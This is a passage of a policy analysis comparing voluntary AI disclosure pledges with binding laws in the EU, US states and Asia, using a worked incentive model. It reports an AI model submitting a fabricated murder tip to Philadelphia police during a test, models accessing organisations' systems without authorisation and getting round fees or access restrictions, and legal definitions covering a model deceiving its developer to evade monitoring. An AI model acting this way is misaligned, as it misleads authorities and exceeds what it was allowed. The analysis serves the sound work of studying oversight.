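Customers also have to know that the reports exist. Suppose only 40% of them do, and the rest value every firm at 50 whatever it publishes. The firm at 80 would then gain only 12 by disclosing first (40% of 30), which is less than the cost of 15, so no firm discloses. Even the safest firm would report only if more than half of customers knew about the reports. The interviewees' complaint that few people understand the framework is therefore serious, because customers who have never heard of it will not think worse of Meta for ignoring it.

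Even well-informed customers should be careful about reading real silence this way, because the model works only when they know that a firm could have disclosed and chose not to. G42 could not have filed a version 1 report, and Meta has disclosed elsewhere by publishing a Seoul framework.

Outside audits could supply some of the missing proof. If one signatory of the White House Accord published a clean report from a credible auditor, customers would have reason to wonder about the other five. But companies would need to publish findings that the Accord allows them to keep within their boards.

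### The dispute over ranking reports

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues met most of their interviewees, along with government officials and academics, at the University of Tokyo. They presented criteria for evaluating Hiroshima reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly.

Ema and colleagues largely accept the objection. They fear that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Companies might work on their scores and neglect real openness. The researchers would rather treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and judge its content in light of the company's industry and culture. They suggest leaving audits to separate schemes.

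There is a good case for ranking, though. Few customers will read hundreds of pages of reports, but many would look at a list of scores. In the four-firm example, a reliable list could get more than half of customers to pay attention, which is enough to make the safest firm disclose. Bogen and colleagues argue that early participants can improve their reputation just by reporting, but that the framework becomes more valuable when readers can tell the best companies from those with a lot to improve.

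Companies also have an interest in avoiding comparison. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may resist it if it would expose weaknesses, so company objections warrant some caution. Industry has accepted comparison in principle. The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) from Business at OECD, which speaks for business groups, welcomed the framework partly because a common format could make companies' safety measures easier to compare. It also described reporting as voluntary and at each organisation's discretion.

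In this model, the fear that companies will drop out is justified if a ranking covers only those that report. The firm at 40 would then come last in public, while the firm at 20 would not appear at all. Embarrassment would give firms another reason not to report, and more of them would stay out. A ranking could avoid this by listing every major developer and marking the missing ones "no report", with a separate label for companies that were ineligible.

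Goodhart's law is a harder problem because outsiders can verify so little in the reports. Scorers would mostly be judging how the reports are written. A scorer who counted good practices would probably give OpenAI's vague answer on incidents more points than NEC's plain admission that it shares none publicly, and companies would soon learn to give vague answers too.

The objectors are right about an overall score for the present reports, but their argument does not rule out every ranking. Outsiders could, for example, rank developers by how many days after a model's release they publish its system card. A company could then improve its position only by publishing sooner, which is the purpose of the ranking, although the scorer would still have to set a minimum standard for the card's content. This would not require the companies' permission, and SaferAI has already scored their safety frameworks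 without it.

Some improvements would help readers without creating a ranking of companies. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter the reports by company size and role, so that they could compare one small deployer with another. Ema and colleagues want each company to name its main audience at the top of its report. Readers would then know not to fault a report written for engineers for being hard for the public to follow.

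### Rewarding reports with public contracts

Bogen and colleagues propose a more direct incentive. Governments in the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, and large companies that use AI, could count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or fund projects.

In the four-firm example, suppose disclosure costs 15 and a report earns a firm extra business worth 6. The firm at 40 would then get 31 by disclosing, rather than 30 by staying silent, so it would report. The firm at 20 would still refuse unless the reward exceeded 15. A modest preference could therefore bring in middling firms, but not the worst one.

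This only works if the buyer can check the reports. A vague report costs less to write than a revealing one, perhaps only 5. If a government pays 6 for any report, all four firms will claim a score of 80 and collect the reward. Participation would rise from two firms to four, but customers would know less than before.

Public buyers have an advantage over ordinary readers because they can demand evidence before signing and can write a supplier's answers into the contract. Larch, the imaginary Canadian developer, might report that outside experts had tested the filter on its model's biological knowledge. A health agency could ask to see the experts' findings and seek compensation if the claim was false. Grossman discusses warranties for a similar reason, because a seller who must pay for a broken promise has an incentive to promise only what it can deliver.

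Officials would still have to decide which reports are meaningful, which would raise a smaller version of the argument about ranking. They could defend a short list of required evidence more easily than a score. They would also need to make allowances for suppliers that cannot report. Under the version 1 rules, a strict preference for companies with reports would have counted against any supplier from Indonesia, Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates, however safe its products were.

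The effect would also depend on how many governments took part. OpenAI could easily ignore a preference in one small country's tenders, but the same preference across the whole Friends Group would be much harder to ignore.

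## How the pledges compare with binding disclosure laws

Governments can also require disclosure instead of encouraging it. The EU, California and South Korea already do so for advanced AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws add deadlines, penalties and official recipients for the disclosures that companies had promised voluntarily. Companies still decide much of what they disclose, and the American laws require them to report only the most serious incidents.

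### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had four duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

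The training summary is the only document companies have to publish. In the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they took the most material. This goes well beyond the Hiroshima Code's weak suggestion on training data.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this group unless its provider can show otherwise, and the Commission can add smaller models. Under Article 55, the provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by attacking it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

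A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make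 it comply.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out its duties briefly and in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the same duties under the Act. By contrast, a company can ignore the Hiroshima Code without having to explain anything. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both were still bound by the Act.

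Under the safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a report on that model's risks. It also brings in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find qualified evaluators. Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

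| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. If Larch, the imaginary Canadian developer, sold its model in the EU, the AI Office could read its full analysis of the pathogen risk, while a French hospital might see a summary or nothing.

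### California, New York and Illinois

California, by contrast, made publication the core of its law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Legislators wrote this narrower bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter one in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach".

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

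A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

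California law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information is enough. A delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now probably break this law if the model were above the threshold.

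SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The AI Act is weaker here, because a company that uses a model only internally largely avoids the Act's duties.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include publishing nothing, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about its compliance, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

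New York's RAISE Act is now very similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

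MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws identical, but the wording differs in one place. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator could use the New York wording to reject a framework that consists of general principles.

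New York also has a regulator better placed to do so. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, funded by large developers. These developers must file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. More serious violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses the department's broad power to make rules. The office may consider using this power to require companies to report or publish more than the act now requires.

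In both states, a "critical safety incident" occurs when someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights and this results in death or injury; when a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; or when a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. It also occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

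A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out specified crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

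Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. The audits could fill the biggest gap in the California model, in which a company writes a framework, assesses itself against it and publishes a summary of the result. How much they help will depend on whether the auditors examine what staff did or only confirm that the paperwork exists.

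### South Korea, Japan and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than a large foreign developer would lose by delaying a product launch for a week. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

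Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, imposes no fines. Companies must cooperate with government policy on AI, and the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. The government must also draw up guidelines in line with international norms, so the Hiroshima principles can influence Japanese policy. As a disclosure law, the act is barely stronger than the Hiroshima Code, though a Japanese company may find it hard to refuse to answer a ministry's questions when the law requires it to cooperate.

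The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty, and states that ratify it must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight", give people affected by important AI decisions enough information to challenge those decisions, and report to the other parties on what they have done. For private companies, each state may apply the treaty's obligations directly or choose other measures that serve the same purpose. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and was still short of that number at the start of 2026. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it.

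### The instruments side by side

The table compares the laws that require the most disclosure with the three main voluntary instruments. Illinois's SB 315 belongs with the other two state laws, but its entry under "Who checks" would also include an independent auditor.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they disclose | To whom | By when | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
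| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, training summary, serious incidents | Mainly the AI Office; business customers; training summary to the public | Summary at release; incidents "without undue delay" | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency report, internal risk summaries, critical incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Report by release; incidents in 15 days | The office reviews incident reports; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
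| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models active in New York | As in California, plus main owners | The public; Department of Financial Services | Report by release; incidents in 72 hours | A new office in the department | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| Hiroshima Code | Any developer of advanced AI that applies it | Abilities, limits, test results, policies | The public and others the developer chooses | No date | Nobody checks the substance | Possible removal from the OECD's brand page |
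| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Safety framework; fuller detail | The public; trusted actors | Framework by February 2025 | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call | States, companies and other bodies that sign | Non-sensitive test findings, known risks | The public; otherwise unspecified | No date | Nobody | Bad publicity |

The laws are clearly stronger in the last three columns. The difference is smaller in the third column, because a large developer that took its Seoul and Hiroshima promises seriously would already publish most of what California requires. The Hiroshima Code is also broader on subjects such as a system's effects on society.

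### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was in an automated test where it generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in information.

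ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes a message in which Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and then described a sighting near a street named on the page. According to Anthropic's account in the article, the test's rules prohibited Claude from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but did not prohibit it from submitting forms.

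The tip went to spam, and detectives never received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company and the police both made it public two days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic may well have had no duty to report this under any of the instruments:

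| Instrument | Did it apply on 18 July? | Was the tip reportable? | Who would hear of a reportable incident, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | No | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | No, even if it had applied | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
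| Illinois SB 315 | No, it starts in 2027 | Not in force | Not in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, without fines | No | The science ministry, through general reports on risk management |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes | No | Nobody, unless the government asks |
| Council of Europe convention | It places duties on states | No | Nobody |
| Hiroshima Code | Yes, as a voluntary code | The developer decides | Recipients the developer chooses, with no deadline |
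| Seoul commitments | Yes, as a pledge | They have no clause on incidents | Trusted actors may receive details, with no deadline |
| Paris Call | No, Anthropic signed on 9 November | Possibly, as a warning sign | Companies and governments, in a "timely" way |

California's definition comes closest to covering the tip, because it includes deception. But the deception must be against the model's own developer, and Claude misled the police. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests that a false tip in a spam folder made a catastrophe more likely. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used enough computing power on Haiku 4.5 for the law to treat it as a frontier model. If it did not, California would encourage the company to report critical incidents but not require it to.

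The EU's definition is broader, but a message about a murder in Philadelphia does not obviously break EU rules or cause any of the other listed harms. If Claude had instead written to the Paris police and named a real person as the killer, Anthropic would have had to consider whether this broke EU rules on personal data, which protect a fundamental right. If it did, the Code would have given Anthropic 15 days to report it.

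The Hiroshima Code does not define an incident, so Anthropic could reasonably treat the tip as one and share what it learned, or decide that sharing was not "appropriate". The Paris Call might have covered the tip as a "material precursor signal" of serious harm, since a model that invents a witness statement could mislead a future investigation. The tip is less clearly an "AI control incident", because the test instructions allowed the model to submit forms.

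But if the tip had counted as a reportable incident everywhere, California's deadline, counted from 28 September, would have been 13 October. Anthropic notified the police in nine days, so an equally quick report to the state would have been on time. In New York, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 1 October.

The New York deadline is also harder to postpone. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. The company had stopped the automated test the day it found the tip. The RAISE Act requires a company to report once it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that a critical incident has occurred, so the company could not wait for a full review if the main facts were already clear.

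But Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. Novaknown attributes this delay to the order in which the company reviewed its old test records, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. None of the fixed deadlines would have shortened this period, because they all start when a company discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement. California requires large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents but sets no time limit for finding them.

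The reports would also mostly have gone to the wrong place. The police department needed to know that a tip in its records was false, but the state laws send ordinary incident reports to an emergency office in California or a financial regulator in New York. Either office could forward a report, though the company itself is required to contact the police only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

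Anthropic's disclosures were therefore voluntary under these instruments. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and getting round fees or access restrictions. The company says it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable use of discretion, but it means the public learned much of what it knows about the Philadelphia case from the police.

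### Where the laws are weak

The tip did little damage, so a law could sensibly leave it out, but the same American definitions also exclude much more serious events. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed earlier in 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In California, even a break-in is not a critical safety incident unless it meets one of the four definitions, which generally require physical injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer. The EU's Code is better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

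Thresholds create other gaps. Suppose Larch trains its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but neither California's law nor New York's would cover it. If Larch used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $400 million, both states would require a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or a summary of its biological tests. The penalty sections of both laws also mention only large developers, so neither state could use them to fine Larch for hiding an incident.

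Computing power is easy to measure, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but neither computing power nor revenue measures how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the world's most capable model and still fall below the revenue threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold will gradually miss a larger number of dangerous models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

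California and New York let companies remove information from published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In one way, this is more generous to companies than the Seoul commitments, because neither state makes them weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society. Larch could remove a test score if necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public would benefit from seeing it.

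The states do require the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and to keep the original for five years. A reader of Larch's report would see that something was missing, and the attorney general could later ask for the full text in a lawsuit. Under the Seoul text, Larch could leave the score out without readers noticing.

A deeper problem is that companies write their own frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but does not say where they should be. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, because its method for deciding is one of the ten subjects its framework covers. A dispute like the one over Google's updated Deep Think mode could easily happen again under the law.

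The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to stop training above a numerical risk level can be penalized if it continues, while one that commits to "take appropriate measures" is much less likely to be. A $1 million penalty is small for a large developer, at 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The embarrassment of losing a case brought by the state would probably matter more.

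A promise that a company writes for itself becomes more useful once a state can enforce it. For example, xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying in June 2026, and Zhu found no explanation. If the change was material and the document served as xAI's framework under SB 53, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can now investigate whether failing to do so broke the law, whereas before 2026 outsiders could only complain.

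### Where pledges reach further

The disclosure laws apply to a small number of companies in a few jurisdictions. Organisations from many more countries can file a report under the Hiroshima process, including small firms that no American frontier AI law would cover. These firms are unlikely to train the most dangerous models, but they put AI into clinics and classrooms, where people need to know its limits.

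Pledges can also cover subjects that legislators left out. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. SB 53 has no such requirement, although a company that writes this promise into its framework must keep it. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for employees and others who report systemic risks. California's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

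Voluntary schemes are also faster to revise than laws. The OECD added questions on AI agents to its questionnaire within 16 months of launching it. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act into law, and had to add rules for general-purpose models during that time. New York's rulemaking power may narrow this gap. However, companies can weaken a pledge as quickly as they can improve it.

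A willing company can most easily go beyond the law in disclosing incidents. Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to describe its models' behaviour more often than its system cards and regular risk reports do. If the Philadelphia tip had been serious enough to report under SB 53, California would have exempted the company's report to the state from public records requests. The public would have been entitled only to the state's yearly summary, which would have anonymised the incident and combined it with others.

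## Whether voluntary pledges lead to law or delay it

In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, sixteen months after companies promised at Seoul to publish one. The United Kingdom, which helped obtain that promise, still has no AI bill. California's law is consistent with the view that voluntary pledges lead to legislation, while the lack of a UK bill is consistent with the view that they delay it.

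### The two arguments

On the first view, pledges prepare the ground for law:

1. Legislators hesitate to require something that no company has shown to be workable.
2. A pledge gets several companies to try a practice and to describe it in similar terms.
3. Companies that already follow the practice lose little when it becomes compulsory, and may want their rivals bound too.
4. Companies that ignore the pledge, or keep it badly, show legislators why a promise is not enough.

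If all this is right, a pledge makes a law on the same subject easier to write and to pass.

On the second view, pledges postpone law:

1. Governments mostly pass difficult laws when they are under pressure to act.
2. A pledge relieves the pressure, because ministers can present it as action.
3. Companies prefer promises they can revise to duties they can't, so they have reason to offer a pledge when a law looks likely.
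4. Negotiating and reviewing pledges takes years, and there is usually another summit to wait for.

The law then arrives later than it would have, or never.

Voluntary pledges could lead to law in some places or at some times and delay it in others. Companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were openly temporary. Wang and colleagues note that the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. By December 2026, California had passed such rules for frontier models, but Congress had not.

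### How safety frameworks became law in California

One of the legislature's reasons for passing SB 53, given at the start of the law, closely matches the first argument. In the text AGORA reproduces, legislators find that major developers have already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". But they also find that not all developers report consistently or fully enough, so reporting must be mandatory.

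The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made the same connection in a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, which describes voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on testing and safety protocols and states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic supported the bill, writing in a letter quoted in the California State Assembly analysis that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

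So legislators acknowledged drawing on voluntary practice, but not on the Seoul commitments in particular. The findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. The Assembly analysis names three inspirations: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the panel's report. Wiener's press release does not mention Seoul either, and the four companies it lists had also signed the White House commitments.

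California may well have arrived at frameworks independently. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the bill already required developers to write a safety and security protocol. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the expert panel then recommended mostly what Newsom had just vetoed. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* reports that Wiener's office revised SB 53 to "more closely align" with the panel's report.

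Two details of SB 53's wording may reflect the influence of the Seoul commitments. The bill covers security for "unreleased model weights", a phrase in the Seoul text, but the White House commitments of July 2023 used it first. Earlier drafts of SB 53 also kept SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocols", which later amendments replaced with "frontier AI frameworks", a term closer to the language of Seoul and of the companies' own documents. The Assembly analysis lists this change among those that answered opponents' concerns but does not explain the choice of words.

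The Assembly analysis bases much of its account of the risks on the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

Seoul's most likely contribution was to increase the number of companies with a framework. Several signatories published theirs only as the Paris deadline arrived. Without that rush, legislators would have found it harder to call frameworks an industry practice. This is an inference that none of these documents confirms.

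### What the legislature left out

Wiener's bill also contained duties that companies had not promised at Seoul, but amendments removed several of them, including independent audits that would have started in 2030. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took companies' assessments of the risks from using models internally out of public view. The remaining requirements on frameworks were close to what the leading developers already did.

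A pledge may limit a law as well as encourage it, if existing practice becomes the most that legislators can pass. This left SB 53 with a gap in verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough".

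Ordinary lobbying explains the cuts at least as well, since companies would have opposed audits whatever pledges they had signed. Illinois has since required audits, so the limit is not fixed. California also provides some evidence against the second argument. Three industry groups asked for changes to the bill in a letter, and the Assembly analysis reproduces much of it. In those passages, the groups objected to the bill's scope, its penalties and the risk to trade secrets, but did not argue that voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary.

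### Japan's guidelines

Japan acknowledged the influence of the Hiroshima Process more openly. In April 2024, six months after the G7 leaders endorsed the Hiroshima Code, Japanese ministries published their *AI Guidelines for Business*. The guidelines ask companies that work with advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima principles, and they refer developers to the Code.

Japan's guidelines support the claim that pledges create shared terms. They are weaker evidence that pledges lead to law, because the guidelines are voluntary too. Japan also chaired the G7 when the group agreed on the Hiroshima principles, so the guidelines may partly reflect Japan's own ideas, which the other six countries had approved.

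Japan's later legislation arguably fits the second argument better. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the then-governing Liberal Democratic Party published a concept note in February 2024 for a law aimed at advanced foundation models with a large effect on society. The act Japan passed the following year imposes no fines. The Hiroshima Process may have made a stricter law seem less urgent, but Japan also wanted to encourage AI, and that alone could explain the outcome.

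### The United Kingdom and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to each system's risks, as well as more transparency and stronger independent oversight. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts complained of the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI, says the reply was due by 14 November.

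On 30 November the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, under British presidency.

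Burnham and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have given several reasons for this order:

- **A common language.** In the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister called the four points the start of a conversation about global guardrails, "because then we are all talking the same language".
- **Britain's position.** At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" with ties to the United States, the EU, China and India, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.
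- **Existing law.** Regulators already apply data protection, equality and consumer law to AI. Ministers could add requirements through a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament, though Burnham conceded that it does not fully deal with AI.
- **Little to regulate at home.** Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes Narayan as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model there.

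The first reason is somewhat persuasive. If Britain wrote its own definition of an incident, developers would have one more definition to apply, and a country that hosts few frontier developers has limited power to get other countries to adopt its version.

Narayan's reason is much weaker. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said that the minister was "overstating the position". A company that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Copyright law does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its London lawsuit against the developer Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Disclosure rules need not depend on where a company trains a model. The EU applies its duties to any company that puts a model on its market, and Britain could do the same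 for the models that its hospitals and schools use.

The UK government has also been selective about international agreements. In September, Norway and Finland launched a declaration on keeping AI under human control, which more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, joined, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. The United Kingdom had not signed when *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on the declaration on 22 September. It later joined the Paris Call, so it may have held off because of timing or to avoid annoying Washington before taking over the G20 presidency.

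Burnham's warnings make the wait harder to defend. The prime minister described a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control, and accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit. Burnham also told MPs that people in the AI companies were saying someone needed to intervene. If so, the companies are less of an obstacle to a law than ministers might have feared.

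On 4 December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles carry no penalties, and the foundation that wrote them did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

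This looks like delay, but pledges did not necessarily cause it. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models. Two years passed without a bill before Burnham proposed the Compact, so the Compact can explain at most why the delay continues. The government has also resisted legislation unrelated to waiting for other countries. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back a bill banning superintelligence, it replied that this was not the right approach. Without the Compact, a government reluctant to regulate might have found another reason to wait.

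### When law shapes the pledges

Law also influences voluntary disclosure. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that the OECD's analysis of the first 20 Hiroshima reports shows an emphasis on EU legislation as a guide to how companies govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is companies' tendency to follow EU rules worldwide because one system is cheaper to run than several.

Most of these companies reported in April 2025, when the AI Act was already law but its duties for general-purpose models were still four months away. They were evidently preparing for the Act before those duties took effect. But it is easy to mention a law in a questionnaire, and a company that cites the Act may have changed very little.

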